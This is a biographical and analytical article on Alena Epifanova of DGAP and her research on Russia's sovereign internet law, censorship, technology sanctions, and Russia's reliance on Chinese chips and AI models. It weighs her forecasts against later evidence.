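# Alena Epifanova: career and work on Russian internet and technology policy

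## Education, career and present post

Alena Epifanova is a political scientist who has worked since 2018 at the German Council on Foreign Relations (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Auswärtige Politik, or DGAP), a foreign policy think tank in Berlin. She studies Russia's internet and technology policy, specifically how the state controls what travels over its networks and where it gets the hardware and software to run them. She became known for *Deciphering Russia's “Sovereign Internet Law”* (2020), a study of the amendments, in force since November 2019, that let the Russian state manage internet traffic centrally. Two months after it came out, the journalist Maxim Edwards called it "widely discussed" in *Could Russia's ‘Sovereign Internet’ go international?* (2020) and told her in an interview that it was the first report to stress the law's international side.

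### Education and early work

Epifanova studied political science at Altai State University in Barnaul, Siberia, and at the Free University of Berlin. Her DGAP staff profile, dated October 2023, does not list the years or degrees. In 2015 she received the International Parliamentary Scholarship of the German Bundestag, which brings young graduates from abroad to Berlin to work in the office of a member of parliament. She is also an alumna of the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the political foundation close to Germany's liberal Free Democratic Party.

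Her jobs before DGAP are also undated. At the European Academy Berlin, which runs courses in civic and European education, she supported a program on good governance for officials from Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. At the Centre international de formation européenne, a teaching institute for European studies, she worked in a program supporting doctoral researchers in Central Asia and the South Caucasus. She also did freelance research for *OSTEUROPA*, a German journal on Eastern Europe, and for the Institute for European Politics in Berlin.

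As DGAP describes it, this work concerned the countries around Russia, not the internet. She has since returned to one of them, Armenia, in a report on its digital governance.

DGAP lists her languages as English, German, Russian and Polish. She has published in English and German, and Edwards printed most of her interview answers in Russian beside an English version. Her stated areas of expertise are Russia's internet and technology policy, German-Russian relations and Russian domestic politics. In her papers, she treats networks and chips mainly as instruments of the Russian leadership and addresses her advice to Germany and the European Union.

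### DGAP and her posts there

DGAP, founded in 1955, is a non-profit membership association. Its money comes from members' fees, the German Foreign Office, foundations and companies. Its Research Institute has around 75 experts, according to DGAP. About half are permanently employed research fellows, and the rest are associate fellows on contract. Fellows write papers, answer questions from the press and brief political decision-makers, sometimes confidentially. The institute publishes memos, policy briefs, analyses and reports, all free to read. Epifanova's main papers on Russia from 2020, 2022 and 2023 are analyses, and her paper on Armenia is a report.

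She joined the Robert Bosch Center for Central and Eastern Europe, Russia and Central Asia as a program officer in May 2018. *Schleichende Nationalisierung* ("Creeping nationalization"; Dietrich and Epifanova 2020), an article in DGAP's journal *Internationale Politik*, gives her job title in German as *Programmmitarbeiterin*, literally a member of a program's staff. At a think tank, such a post usually means running projects and events, while a fellow mainly does research. Epifanova also did research as a program officer, and wrote the paper that made her known while in that post.

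That post ended in February 2021. A year later, *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (2022), which she wrote with Philipp Dietrich, listed her as a research fellow in the International Order and Democracy Program. Her byline on *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (June 2023) listed her at the Center for Order and Governance in Eastern Europe, Russia, and Central Asia.

The three names probably refer to one team, or to something close to it. Stefan Meister, a specialist on Russia and its neighbors, led the Robert Bosch Center from 2017 to 2019, so he was its head when Epifanova arrived. He then ran the South Caucasus office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, for two years. DGAP names him as head of the present center, and he earlier headed the International Order and Democracy Program. The region in the unit's title has also hardly changed.

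Meister chaired a DGAP event on the 2022 study, where Epifanova and Dietrich presented their findings. Two lawyers joined them, Nikita Istomin of the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda and Natalia Krapiva of the international digital rights group Access Now. Epifanova has also been a guest on a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. In the episode *Can Digital Sovereignty Ever Be More Than a Myth in Russia?*, she and Janis Kluge of the Berlin research institute SWP discussed with the host, Alexander Gabuev, whether Russia could replace foreign telecom equipment and what effect sanctions on it might have.

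The latest source that gives Epifanova's post is her DGAP profile of October 2023, which lists her as a research fellow in the Center for Order and Governance in Eastern Europe, Russia, and Central Asia. She was still publishing with DGAP in early October 2026, when it listed *Armenia: Digital Transformation and Governance Gaps* among its publications, with her as the only author and no post beside her name. She may well hold the same job, but the listing doesn't show whether she is on the staff or an associate. The center's main topics still include Russia's sovereign internet, along with elite change in Russia and civil society in Armenia.

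### The networks and tools behind her subject

Epifanova's papers are written for readers with some knowledge of how the internet works in Russia. The RuNet is the networks, sites and services that make up the Russian part of the internet. Internet providers connect homes and offices. The larger ones run their own networks, which swap traffic at exchange points and reach the rest of the world over cables that cross the border. Data can usually take many routes, so if one line fails, the traffic goes around it.

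How far a government can control the internet depends heavily on how many gateways there are. Iran has few, and the state controls all of its providers, so it could cut off most of the country's internet for several days in November 2019. China built its controls in the internet's early days, but Russia did not. Dietrich and Epifanova recount that Russia's networks grew piece by piece into the global internet from the early 1990s, with countless nodes and foreign links. In January 2020 Epifanova put the number of providers on Russia's borders at more than 40 and found no large "choke points", the few nodes through which all traffic must pass in a country like Iran. The Russian state therefore had to order a great many companies to block content and rely on them to comply.

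Roskomnadzor, the agency that gives those orders, supervises and censors internet media and is also Russia's data protection regulator. It has no independence from the government. *Circumventing the Sovereignization of the Russian Internet*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, describes it as a federal service under the communications ministry. Russia has had a register of banned websites since 2012. The register first covered content such as child pornography and drugs, and in 2014 lawmakers extended it to extremist content and calls to riot or join mass protests.

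The simplest way to enforce a ban on an online service is to block its address. Every packet carries its destination address, so a provider can refuse to deliver packets bound for a forbidden one. Roskomnadzor tried this against the messaging app Telegram in 2018 and failed. One of Telegram's ways around the ban was "domain fronting", in which a user appears to connect to a permitted site, but the encrypted request goes to the forbidden service on the same host. Blocking the host would also block the permitted sites.

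Deep packet inspection is more precise. Equipment at a provider's hubs examines the packets themselves, works out which service or app each belongs to, and then lets it through, slows it or drops it. Throttling means slowing a service until people give up on it, without formally blocking it. Encryption protects users only in part. It hides which YouTube video someone is watching, but the provider can still see how much traffic is going to YouTube, which is enough for a censor to slow down the whole service.

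A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destination of a user's traffic. The user's device opens an encrypted link to a server elsewhere, often abroad, which fetches the page. The provider sees only a connection to the VPN server, but that connection can have a recognizable pattern, and the Russian authorities also use deep packet inspection to look for VPNs and shut them down. A VPN does not help if the state cuts the lines, because the device needs a working connection to reach the server.

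The RuNet has changed a good deal since Epifanova began writing about it. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026), a policy brief based on three datasets of shutdowns, outages and blocked sites, found a sharp rise in all kinds of disruption since 2022. It traced the rise to a longer shift from fairly decentralized regulation to central equipment that can monitor and filter traffic on a large scale. Maria Kolomychenko wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia's “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026) that Russia spent years concentrating internet infrastructure on its own territory, leaving that infrastructure within reach of Ukrainian drones.

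## Papers on the sovereign internet law and digital sovereignty, 2020 to February 2022

Epifanova's paper on the sovereign internet law came out on January 16, 2020, eleven weeks after the law took effect, when little had changed for Russian internet users. In *Will Russia Enforce Its New Internet Laws in 2020?*, a Moscow Times article written around New Year, Mikhail Klimarev, director of the nonprofit Internet Defense Society, predicted that Russia would pass more internet laws and that they would not work. Epifanova also judged that full implementation would be "extremely difficult". She still took the law seriously because it gave the state a legal basis for central control and because she saw it as a means of intimidation even before the technology was ready.

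### What the law requires

The amendments changed two existing laws, on communications and on information, and some were not due to take effect until January 2021. Epifanova singled out three of the amendments.

The first obliges providers to install "technical equipment for counteracting threats" (TSPU in Russian), which Roskomnadzor supplies free of charge and controls. Some providers had used deep packet inspection since 2012, but most had not, because they had to pay for it themselves. Having its own equipment on their networks would also let the agency filter traffic without the providers' cooperation. Lawmakers did not specify a technology, and the government had not yet issued technical requirements. Epifanova inferred from press reports of trials in the Urals that the equipment would use deep packet inspection, at least in part.

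The second amendment lets Roskomnadzor take over management of the whole network in case of a "threat". A draft decree defined this broadly, as users being unable to connect to each other, equipment failing in a natural disaster, or hackers mounting an attack that providers could not resist. Providers would then have to follow the agency's routing instructions, keep traffic off foreign networks and exchange it only at points that Roskomnadzor monitors. Owners of cross-border lines must also report what the lines are for and what facilities are on them.

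Epifanova worried most that the state could force traffic through a few supervised points, creating the choke points that Russia's network lacked and, with them, a "kill switch" for most of the Russian internet.

The third amendment provides for a national version of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of servers. Root servers at the top of the system hold the records for endings such as .ru and .de. ICANN, a nonprofit based in California, coordinates the system worldwide. Russia planned its own root servers under rules set by Roskomnadzor. If it cut itself off from the global system and relied on these alone, Russian sites would become unavailable abroad, and Russian users would probably lose access to the global DNS. Epifanova noted that no country had ever made a national DNS work.

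### Why the state wanted it

In an explanatory note, Russian lawmakers justified the sovereign internet law as a defensive measure, citing the "aggressive nature" of the US cyber strategy of September 2018 and the danger that Russia might be cut off from the internet. Epifanova answered that even if the US government tampered with all ten of the 13 root servers located in the United States, the other three and many lesser name servers would still hold the Russian records, and operators would stop copying from the altered servers once they noticed. She also thought that ICANN's independence almost entirely ruled out US interference.

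She therefore identified three other aims of the state: to monitor the internet and curb the opposition before the 2021 parliamentary and 2024 presidential elections, to become the network's main regulator, and to set a precedent for other governments. Carnegie Endowment's *Russia’s Sovereign Internet Law Will Kill Innovation* (2019) had given a similar domestic explanation nine months earlier, citing protests and the authorities' falling ratings.

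Her paper is not quite consistent about how far Russia meant to go. She wrote that Russia was trying only to create a precedent, not to isolate itself. But she also wrote that a national DNS makes sense only for a country that has chosen long-term and complete isolation.

Sherman (2021) cited Epifanova's paper in *Reassessing RuNet*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Sherman agreed that the law was a cover for extending repression online, but held that the Kremlin's fear of a US cyber threat was also genuine. According to Sherman, Russian leaders had for years seen protests and leaks, from the "color revolutions" in Georgia and Ukraine to the Panama Papers, as Western attempts to destabilize Russia.

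If Sherman is right, proving that the United States could not easily disconnect Russia doesn't show what Russian leaders believed. Sherman's reading seems better, and Epifanova later moved toward it. Epifanova and Dietrich wrote in their 2022 study that the Kremlin "fears" being cut off even though this is technically almost impossible.

In *Contextualizing sovereignty*, a 2021 article in the journal *First Monday*, Kolozaridi and Muravyov made a broader criticism of the literature on the law, arguing that scholars had largely overlooked what "sovereign" and "internet" mean in the Russian case. They also drew attention to unequal power in global internet governance. Epifanova recorded Russia's complaints about ICANN but gave them little weight.

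### Her forecasts and advice in 2020

Epifanova saw several obstacles to full implementation. One was the number of hubs where traffic crosses the border. There were several hundred, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, and the authorities did not know about all of them. Russians also relied on Google, Facebook and other foreign services that had no easy domestic replacement. Shutting them down would hurt the economy and probably cause an outcry. For these reasons the state already enforced its existing internet laws selectively, and she told Edwards in February 2020 that she expected the same "pragmatic and selective approach" to this one.

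Even so, she forecast tighter control. She expected specialists to get around the filters, so the burden would fall on ordinary users. Roskomnadzor could also use throttling to put enormous pressure on firms that did not comply. Foreign companies would suffer from network failures too and would have little chance of recovering their losses.

The first tests gave some support to the warning about failures. When the digital development ministry ran a series of tests on December 23, 2019, users in Moscow, St. Petersburg and at least three other cities had trouble getting online, according to The Moscow Times (2021). Sherman recounts that officials said the test had succeeded and that users would not have noticed any difference.

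Epifanova expected Russia to rely more on Chinese technology. She also expected the global internet to break up faster into a "splinternet" of national networks with incompatible rules and standards. She told Edwards that the Central Asian republics were possible "digital allies". She thought the Russian model, if it worked, could attract other authoritarian governments because it cost less than China's.

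Her advice to Germany and the EU was fairly general. She said they should study Russia's real aims, as distinct from its declared ones, and assess the risks to European companies and civil society groups. She wanted the European Commission to devise ways of protecting them but did not suggest any. She urged Germany to use its upcoming EU presidency, in the second half of 2020, to support the existing "multi-stakeholder" model, in which companies and civil society help govern the internet alongside states. She also wanted common legal standards across borders and a larger role for the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

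### Laws ahead of the technology

In their German article of spring 2020, Dietrich and Epifanova stressed that foreign services, as well as cables and exchange points, tie the RuNet to the global internet. Google and Facebook were among the most used sites in Russia but stored their users' data outside the country, which left the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with very limited access to it. They concluded that the state could enforce its control only by gradually reducing Russia's dependence on foreign services.

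They described the measures the state was using. A law of December 2019 required makers of phones, computers and smart TVs to preinstall Russian software. In January 2020 President Vladimir Putin called for "socially relevant" Russian services not to count toward users' data allowances. Since the state could not simply ban Google or Facebook, it would put them at such a disadvantage that users moved, apparently by choice, to services it could monitor. The government also wanted more than half of the software used by public bodies and state companies to be Russian by 2021. At the time, the share in state companies was about 10 percent.

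In December 2021, when Epifanova appeared on the Carnegie podcast *Can Digital Sovereignty Ever Be More Than a Myth in Russia?*, the share was still about 10 percent, while the state considered around 60 percent safe. She said that many companies found the Russian products worse and that nobody could replace a whole digital system "with one click". One way around the rules was to take open-source code, which anyone may copy and modify, and certify the result as Russian. Janis Kluge described a similar practice in hardware, where the state "managed to fool itself" by counting mostly imported equipment as Russian.

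Epifanova also spoke of "fearmongers", a term she had heard from people in Moscow's IT industry for those who exploit the leadership's sense of vulnerability to press for more control. Kluge gave the example of Rostec, a state arms conglomerate that obtained subsidies by promising Russian 5G equipment.

In *Digital Sovereignty on Paper*, published in October 2020 by the Kennan Institute, a Washington research center on Russia, Epifanova argued that neither Moscow nor anyone else could "legislate digital sovereignty into existence". The government had promised software firms tax cuts and set aside 21.4 billion rubles for domestic 5G technology, but she thought these measures could never close the gap with countries that had built up their technology sectors over decades. The infrastructure part of the state's "Digital Economy" program had met one of its ten goals for the second quarter of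 2020. The government had adopted the by-laws needed for the sovereign internet law, but the technical work was far behind schedule.

### Censorship works better than expected

Epifanova had changed her mind about the filtering equipment by February 21, 2022, when *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* was published. She and Dietrich wrote the study as part of a project funded by the German Foreign Office. It divides digital sovereignty into two goals. "Sovereign internet" means state control over the information that people create and share online within Russia. "Technology sovereignty" means the ability to make and use one's own technology without depending critically on others. They found that Russia was succeeding at the first goal, and that this was partly why it was failing at the second.

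Their evidence on censorship came mostly from 2021. Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter that March because the company refused to block posts. Before the parliamentary election in September, the agency blocked almost every platform linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, with little damage to other sites. It blocked six VPN providers the same month and began blocking the anonymity service Tor in December. Google and Apple removed Navalny's voting app from their stores after the authorities threatened their employees with prosecution.

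This was close to what Epifanova had forecast in January 2020, including the use of the new powers around the 2021 election. It was also evidence against Klimarev's view that the laws would not work. The Twitter case alone was less conclusive. Sherman called it "semi-failed" because it disrupted other services, while Epifanova and Dietrich considered it effective enough, partly because it showed what the authorities could now do. The more precise blocking that autumn supports their view.

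The national DNS had advanced less. From early 2021 providers had to connect to it, but they could still use the global system in parallel, and some preferred to pay the low fines for not connecting. According to the paper, new encrypted protocols that hide even the name of the site a user is visiting made deep packet inspection almost useless. The government had proposed banning these protocols.

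They also thought YouTube might be throttled next, but doubted that Roskomnadzor would risk it. YouTube shares a delivery network with other Google services, and slowing it would anger far more people than slowing Twitter had. Kuznetsov (2025) argues in *Russian Internet Infrastructure in the Age of Digital Sovereignty and Infrastructural Coercion* that such concerns about cost and public discontent counted for much less after the invasion of Ukraine, and that the state rapidly extended the filtering equipment.

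### Chips, software and state spending

The study examined each of the main technology fields and found a Russian product in most of them, usually built on a foreign one.

| Field | Russian alternative | What Russia still depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Baikal and Elbrus | TSMC in Taiwan made both; Baikal also used designs from the British firm ARM |
| 5G equipment | None before 2024 at the earliest, from Rostec | Foreign suppliers, mainly Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei |
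| Operating systems, all devices | Astra Linux | Windows had more than 53 percent of the market, all Linux systems about 1 percent |
| Mobile operating systems | Aurora, based on the Finnish system Sailfish | Android and Apple's iOS together had 99.5 percent |
| Cloud computing | Rostelecom, SberCloud, Yandex and others | Russian firms also resold Microsoft, Google and Amazon services |

The case is strongest for chips. Baikal was receiving about 5,000 processors a month that were roughly as fast as Intel's cheapest 2017 models. Russia could make simpler chips, such as those in bank cards, but no memory chips or storage drives. TSMC's own machines came from Europe, where the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of equipment for the most advanced chips.

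5G also faced a domestic obstacle because the security services occupied the most suitable radio frequencies and would not give them up. That left operators with a band that would make the network slower and more expensive to build.

The case is weaker for cloud computing, because Epifanova and Dietrich had no figures for foreign companies' share of the Russian market. They assumed this share was large because Russian companies had less than 1 percent of the world market, but that is weak evidence of who serves customers inside Russia.

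They thought Russia had talent, including strong engineers and successful companies such as Yandex, but that the state was spending too little and driving people away. Russia spent a little over 1 percent of its economic output on research and development, compared with 2 to 2.14 percent in China, 2.7 to 2.8 percent in the United States and 2.8 to 3.1 percent in Germany. The government had wanted innovative products to reach a 25 percent share by 2020, but they remained at 6 percent. In a survey of Russian IT students, 53 percent said they would like to leave the country.

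Artificial intelligence takes up only about a page of the study, and Epifanova does not appear to have written a separate paper on it. Russia adopted an AI strategy in October 2019 and planned to spend 244 billion rubles (about $3.3 billion) through 2024. This was comparable to British or German funding but far below American or Chinese funding, and the government had already cut the federal AI program. The authors thought it more important to look at who was driving the work, above all Sber, the state-owned bank formerly called Sberbank. Sber had money, a great deal of customer data and the support of a state interested in military uses. Russia had seven of the world's 500 most powerful computers, while China had 173 and the United States 149. The authors expected Russia to develop AI for certain niches and regions but not to lead.

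### China and the advice of February 2022

Epifanova also revised her forecast about China. In October 2020, she thought Russia was more likely to drift toward Chinese technology than to become technologically independent. In their 2022 study, she and Dietrich wrote that Russia was "very reluctant" to switch from Western to Chinese IT suppliers. They drew on interviews in Moscow in July 2021 with people from the IT sector, academics and journalists.

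Russian security services distrusted Chinese equipment, and Chinese suppliers were exposed to US sanctions. Kluge had mentioned this exposure on the podcast, saying the sanctions had already made it hard to buy a high-end Huawei phone in Russia. Nokia had agreed in the fall of 2021 to make 4G and 5G base stations in Russia with a local partner.

The authors thought, however, that Russia might have an advantage over China as a model for other governments. Its system offered less complete surveillance, but it was cheaper and technically easier to copy. Epifanova had made this argument to Edwards two years earlier, but now there was evidence that the filtering worked.

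The authors advised Germany and the EU to coordinate with the United States and use Russia's dependence as leverage to deter it if the conflict escalated, while weighing the harm to ordinary Russians. They called for tighter export controls to keep Western technology from being used for surveillance, and for pressure on Google and Meta to adopt policies that protected users in Russia. But they also wanted to keep up the dialogue with Russian IT businesses and expand scientific cooperation, except on projects with a military use.

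On the podcast ten weeks earlier, Alexander Gabuev had asked whether sanctions on civilian telecoms were a myth spread by fearmongers. Kluge thought them possible but "very far down the road in nightmare scenarios". By the time the study came out, the Biden administration was considering cutting Russia off from global electronics supplies if it invaded Ukraine. Russia invaded three days after the study's release, and Western governments began imposing the kind of technology sanctions they had been threatening.

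## Papers on technology sanctions and digital repression, 2022 to 2024

Epifanova first assessed the new sanctions in *Russia's Technological Isolation*, a commentary DGAP published on April 6, 2022, six weeks after the invasion. She thought the loss of maintenance and updates would hurt Russia more than the end of new sales, because its industry, logistics and energy firms relied on business software from SAP and Oracle. She warned that these firms would no longer be able to run their databases once their current versions expired. She doubted that China could fill the gap, since it needed imports to make its own chips and was unlikely to risk US penalties.

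She made a similar case about five weeks into the war at a Kennan Institute panel, recorded in Wilson Center's *Confronting Russian Cyber Censorship*. The other speakers talked mainly about the destruction of independent media, while Epifanova said that Russian companies had long avoided switching to domestic products and "now they have no other choice". The DGAP event on her study with Dietrich, also held after the invasion, addressed whether China could replace the West as Russia's main IT supplier. She answered that question more fully in *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (June 5, 2023).

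### What the sanctions covered

Export controls are legal limits on selling listed goods or technologies to a country. Western governments had applied some to Russia since 2014, mostly on goods with military uses. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they extended them to a wide range of commercial technology. Epifanova explains that US companies needed a license to ship electronics, computers, sensors, lasers or telecom equipment to Russia, and that the US Commerce Department refused licenses for anything that would benefit the Russian government or defense sector.

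The strictest measure was the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad. If a factory anywhere uses listed US equipment, components or technology to make a product, it needs a US license to send that product to Russia. Almost all advanced chips are designed or made with US software or tools, so the rule covers them. The US had earlier used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, but Russia was the first whole country it targeted. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others adopted similar controls.

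Governments also listed particular organizations. The US put more than 450 in Russia on its export list, including the makers of the Baikal and Elbrus processors. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which trains physicists and computer scientists, lost its Western suppliers and could no longer take part in joint conferences. Epifanova saw a weakness in how the EU decides on restrictions jointly but leaves each member state to carry them out.

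### Few complete exits

Dozens of global IT companies had announced they were suspending business in Russia, but Epifanova found that few had left completely. A project affiliated with the Kyiv School of Economics found that only 10 of 192 foreign IT companies had sold at least part of their business to a local partner and left the market. Microsoft had stopped new sales but still serviced software it had already sold, and Intel had resumed offering driver downloads. Many firms could not cancel existing contracts without risking lawsuits.

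However, she went too far when she wrote in her summary that the sanctions had not prevented "most" Western tech companies from continuing to do business with Russia. In the same Kyiv count, another 55 percent of companies had ceased or suspended operations. She also cited a Yale University list of 267 companies, 79 percent of which had either withdrawn (91) or suspended services, sales and shipments (120). Most of the 19 that were still investing were based in China. Her evidence supports the narrower claim that formal exits were rare and Western products remained in wide use.

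### China's help and its limits

By late 2022 Russia was again importing nearly as many chips per month as before the war, and more than half came from China. Chinese brands held as much as 70 percent of Russia's smartphone market by early 2023, compared with 50 percent the year before. Epifanova noted that these phones, except Huawei's, still ran on Google's Android.

She argued that Chinese help to Russia had limits. Chinese companies feared secondary sanctions, which are penalties on firms in third countries that do business with a sanctioned state or company. So the firms moving into Russia were mostly smaller ones with little business in the West. Huawei stopped importing base stations for Russian mobile operators, and the Russian revenue of ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecom equipment, fell by more than two-thirds in 2022. She and Dietrich had found distrust of Chinese suppliers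 in Russia in 2022, and the distrust was mutual. The Chinese government banned exports to Russia of its Loongson processors, which China's own arms industry uses.

Later evidence mostly supports Epifanova. Dąbrowska (2024), in *How Russia is Trying to Take the Sting out of Western Technological Sanctions*, found that joint projects with China in the digital economy were still scarce because of the same fear of penalties. Zavadskaya (2026), in *Russia's new digital authoritarianism*, reports that China's share of Russian imports rose from 23 percent in 2021 to 57 percent in 2024, but that its exports of goods with both civilian and military uses fell in 2024 after the United States put more pressure on Chinese banks and firms. The rise in imports bears out Epifanova's 2020 forecast that Russia would rely more on China, and the fall in exports supports her 2023 advice that the EU and its partners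 should use China's need for Western technology as leverage.

### Grey imports and unlicensed software

Russia's leaders had promised technological independence, but Epifanova found that they legalized grey imports, goods brought in through third countries without the maker's consent, instead of switching to domestic products. Electronics arrived from Kazakhstan, Armenia, Turkey and above all China. The digital ministry was also preparing a rule that would let companies use foreign software without the owner's permission if they paid into a special fund. According to the ministry, only 20 percent of the software used by Russian companies had sufficiently mature domestic equivalents.

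This differed from the outcome she had warned of in April 2022. The foreign software kept running, but without reliable updates it was easier to hack. She also expected the rule to delay the move to Russian products, since companies would have little reason to switch. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* suggests she was right about the delay. Foreign software still has a significant share in key industrial sectors, and in a 2024 survey 30 percent of companies said that "import substitution" had in effect meant replacing Western software with Chinese.

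Mobile networks were her main example of physical decline. About 60 percent of the base stations came from Nokia and Ericsson, which had left Russia, and the rest came from Huawei and ZTE. Operators were moving equipment from small towns to the cities. In February 2023, mobile internet was around 7 percent slower than a year earlier outside Moscow and 32 percent faster in Moscow. Epifanova called the regional fall "dramatic", which overstates a 7 percent drop, but the gap between Moscow and the rest of the country supports her point about inequality. She predicted that fast, cheap mobile internet would probably disappear.

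She also expected a shortage of skilled workers. The digital minister had said that about 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022, and some independent estimates were as high as a quarter of the country's 1.7 million IT specialists. The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024) reported that, according to officials, most had returned and the workforce had grown by 13 percent in 2023, to 857,000. That is half the 1.7 million total, so the two figures clearly cover different groups. The official figures also do not settle her main concern, the loss of experienced staff.

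Epifanova concluded that Russia would "dramatically fall behind" leading industrial countries and that a complete switch to other technology would take at least five to ten years, if possible at all. She also cautioned that it would take more time to grasp the sanctions' full effect. The analysis site Re: Russia dropped that caution when it reviewed her paper nine days later. Re: Russia's *Artisanal Digital Authoritarianism* (2023) declared the Russian IT sector "doomed to degrade".

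### Which firms should leave

Epifanova wrote that Western firms that helped the Russian state with military power or surveillance should stop at once, and that governments should sanction them. She wanted firms that provided internet connections and social media, such as Alphabet, Meta, Twitter and the network company Cloudflare, to stay despite pressure from the Russian government, and Western governments to exempt them from sanctions. Russians needed these firms to get news about the war that the state did not control. After the invasion, Cloudflare saw a sharp rise in requests from Russian networks to foreign media, and it decided that leaving "would do more harm than good".

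Epifanova had already distinguished between the Russian public and the state in her April 2022 commentary, and others made similar arguments. According to SCRIPTS, a Berlin research group, experts from several internet organizations opposed broad digital sanctions that year and called for narrow ones against Russia's military and propaganda agencies.

The Russian government also influenced which companies stayed. By the time Epifanova wrote, it had blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, so they mostly reached people who used a VPN. It also required foreign hosting companies to operate a local subsidiary. According to the Internet Society, several left Russia as a result, including Germany's Hetzner, which ended all its Russian contracts in January 2024.

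Her distinction is hardest to apply to network equipment, because the same base station carries both independent news and state propaganda. Epifanova wanted the EU and its partners to stop grey imports of Nokia and Ericsson base stations, but she also expected shortages to worsen internet access outside the big cities, making it harder for people there to reach the platforms she wanted to keep open.

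Maria Kolomychenko, who had reviewed Epifanova's paper before publication, examined this conflict in *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia’s Telecoms Industry*, which DGAP published on March 12, 2024. Using customs data, she estimated that Russia imported more than 75,000 batches of telecom equipment in 2022. Huawei equipment still arrived through distributors even where the company no longer sold it directly. She concluded that the existing networks could support the Russian economy for at least another ten years and that sanctions on them would not shorten the war.

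The shortages hurt ordinary users. Operators raised their prices and installed over 60 percent fewer new base stations. The state company Rostelecom cut its 2023 program for remote settlements from 2,000 stations to 1,000, which left more people with only state television. Kolomychenko advised the EU to fund tools for getting around censorship instead of tightening these sanctions.

Kolomychenko's evidence on users is strong and weakens Epifanova's case for cutting off civilian base stations. But the two are closer on the state of the networks than their conclusions suggest. Re: Russia (2024) concluded from Kolomychenko's figures that the Russian telecom market had "actually stopped developing" and that companies were mostly patching holes. This fits Epifanova's forecast of stagnation but not her expectation of visible decline.

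Kolomychenko also argued that sanctions were helping the Kremlin build a separate Russian internet, because it would find domestic and Chinese equipment easier to control. This was largely a prediction, since by her own account Russian equipment had only 5 to 18 percent of the market, depending on the type, and the government had put off the full switch to 2028. Sanctions were also not the only cause. DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024) describes technological isolation as both a reality and "a desired goal for Moscow" that long predates the invasion.

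### Chinese models in Russian AI

In 2023 Epifanova analyzed Russia's development of artificial intelligence mainly in terms of its access to chips. Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading makers, Nvidia and AMD, had stopped doing business with Russia. Yandex used Nvidia chips for products including its voice assistant and cloud platform. The United States had also restricted sales of the best GPUs to China, so China had few to pass on to Russia. Epifanova concluded that Russia's AI development "directly depends" on how well China withstood this pressure, and she saw no sign that Beijing would help Russia with emerging technologies.

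This has held up for hardware. Russia looked into having its Baikal and Elbrus processors made in China after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped shipping them, but according to The Russia Program, Chinese factories refused for fear of secondary sanctions. RFE/RL (2025) reported that Putin told the government and Sber at the end of 2024 to deepen cooperation with China on AI, and Sber planned joint research. The Moscow Times judged in January 2025 that Chinese labs seemed "broadly uninterested" in the Russian market.

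Russian developers found another route that Epifanova had not considered, which was to use open models from Chinese companies. Anyone can download these models, adapt them and run them on their own machines. T-Bank, a Russian bank, built its language models on Alibaba's Qwen and says this saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch. Secondary sanctions do little to stop this because nobody has to sell anything to Russia.

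Businesses in Russia also use the Chinese models directly. In the first half of 2026, Qwen and DeepSeek processed almost 35 percent of the text on Yandex's AI platform for companies, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Yandex's own models processed 54 percent, and an open model from OpenAI processed 7.5 percent. On a rival platform owned by the telecom operator MTS, use of Chinese models was 11 times higher in those six months than in all of 2025. Customers there and elsewhere liked the Chinese models' low prices, and sanctions made Western models harder to pay for.

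Sources disagree on how far the main Russian AI models are based on Chinese ones. The Russia Program writes that models from Yandex and Sber are "reportedly" based on Chinese models and that Russian firms lack the GPUs to train large models from scratch. Sber denied this in TechNode Global, saying it trains its own models from the start. Russia's AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Yandex, likewise calls its members' models a "sovereign stack". Sber and the alliance both have an interest in making these claims, but The Russia Program's evidence of reliance on Chinese models is much firmer for T-Bank than for Yandex or Sber.

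This dependence is weaker than the one Epifanova described in telecoms, because no one can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. Still, it has not made Russia a leader in AI. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes Sber's GigaChat as a niche product, mainly for the state sector. This fits Epifanova's forecast that Russia would fall behind, but Kiselev puts much of the blame on weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, both of which long predate the sanctions.

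### Surveillance and disinformation

In 2023 Epifanova also published an article on Russia and China in *Internationale Politik* with Valentin Weber, a DGAP fellow who works on geopolitics and technology. *Spionieren, kontrollieren, desinformieren* ("Spying, controlling, disinforming") argues that both governments have turned technologies once expected to free people into tools for controlling them.

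The paper's main Russian example is SORM, a system that lets the FSB monitor, store and filter phone and internet traffic. Russia has exported it to Kazakhstan, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan, and Russian state-controlled firms compete with Chinese suppliers of surveillance systems in Central Asia. China sells such systems more widely, and according to the paper, governments used Huawei technology to censor media in Burundi and suppress opposition movements in Nigeria.

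The two countries differ more in their cyber operations. Russia favors disruptive attacks, often on countries it is also attacking militarily, though in Ukraine these achieved less than expected. It also tolerates cybercriminals as long as they spare Russia and other former Soviet republics. About 70 percent of the money extorted with ransomware could be traced to Russia. China concentrates on espionage. Every day from 2013 to 2018, data flowed secretly to China from the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese companies had built and equipped.

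According to the paper, China is learning from Russia how to spread disinformation. Chinese diplomats spread several contradictory theories about the origin of the coronavirus, much as Russian campaigns had done on other subjects, and Chinese media repeated the Kremlin's account of the war in Ukraine.

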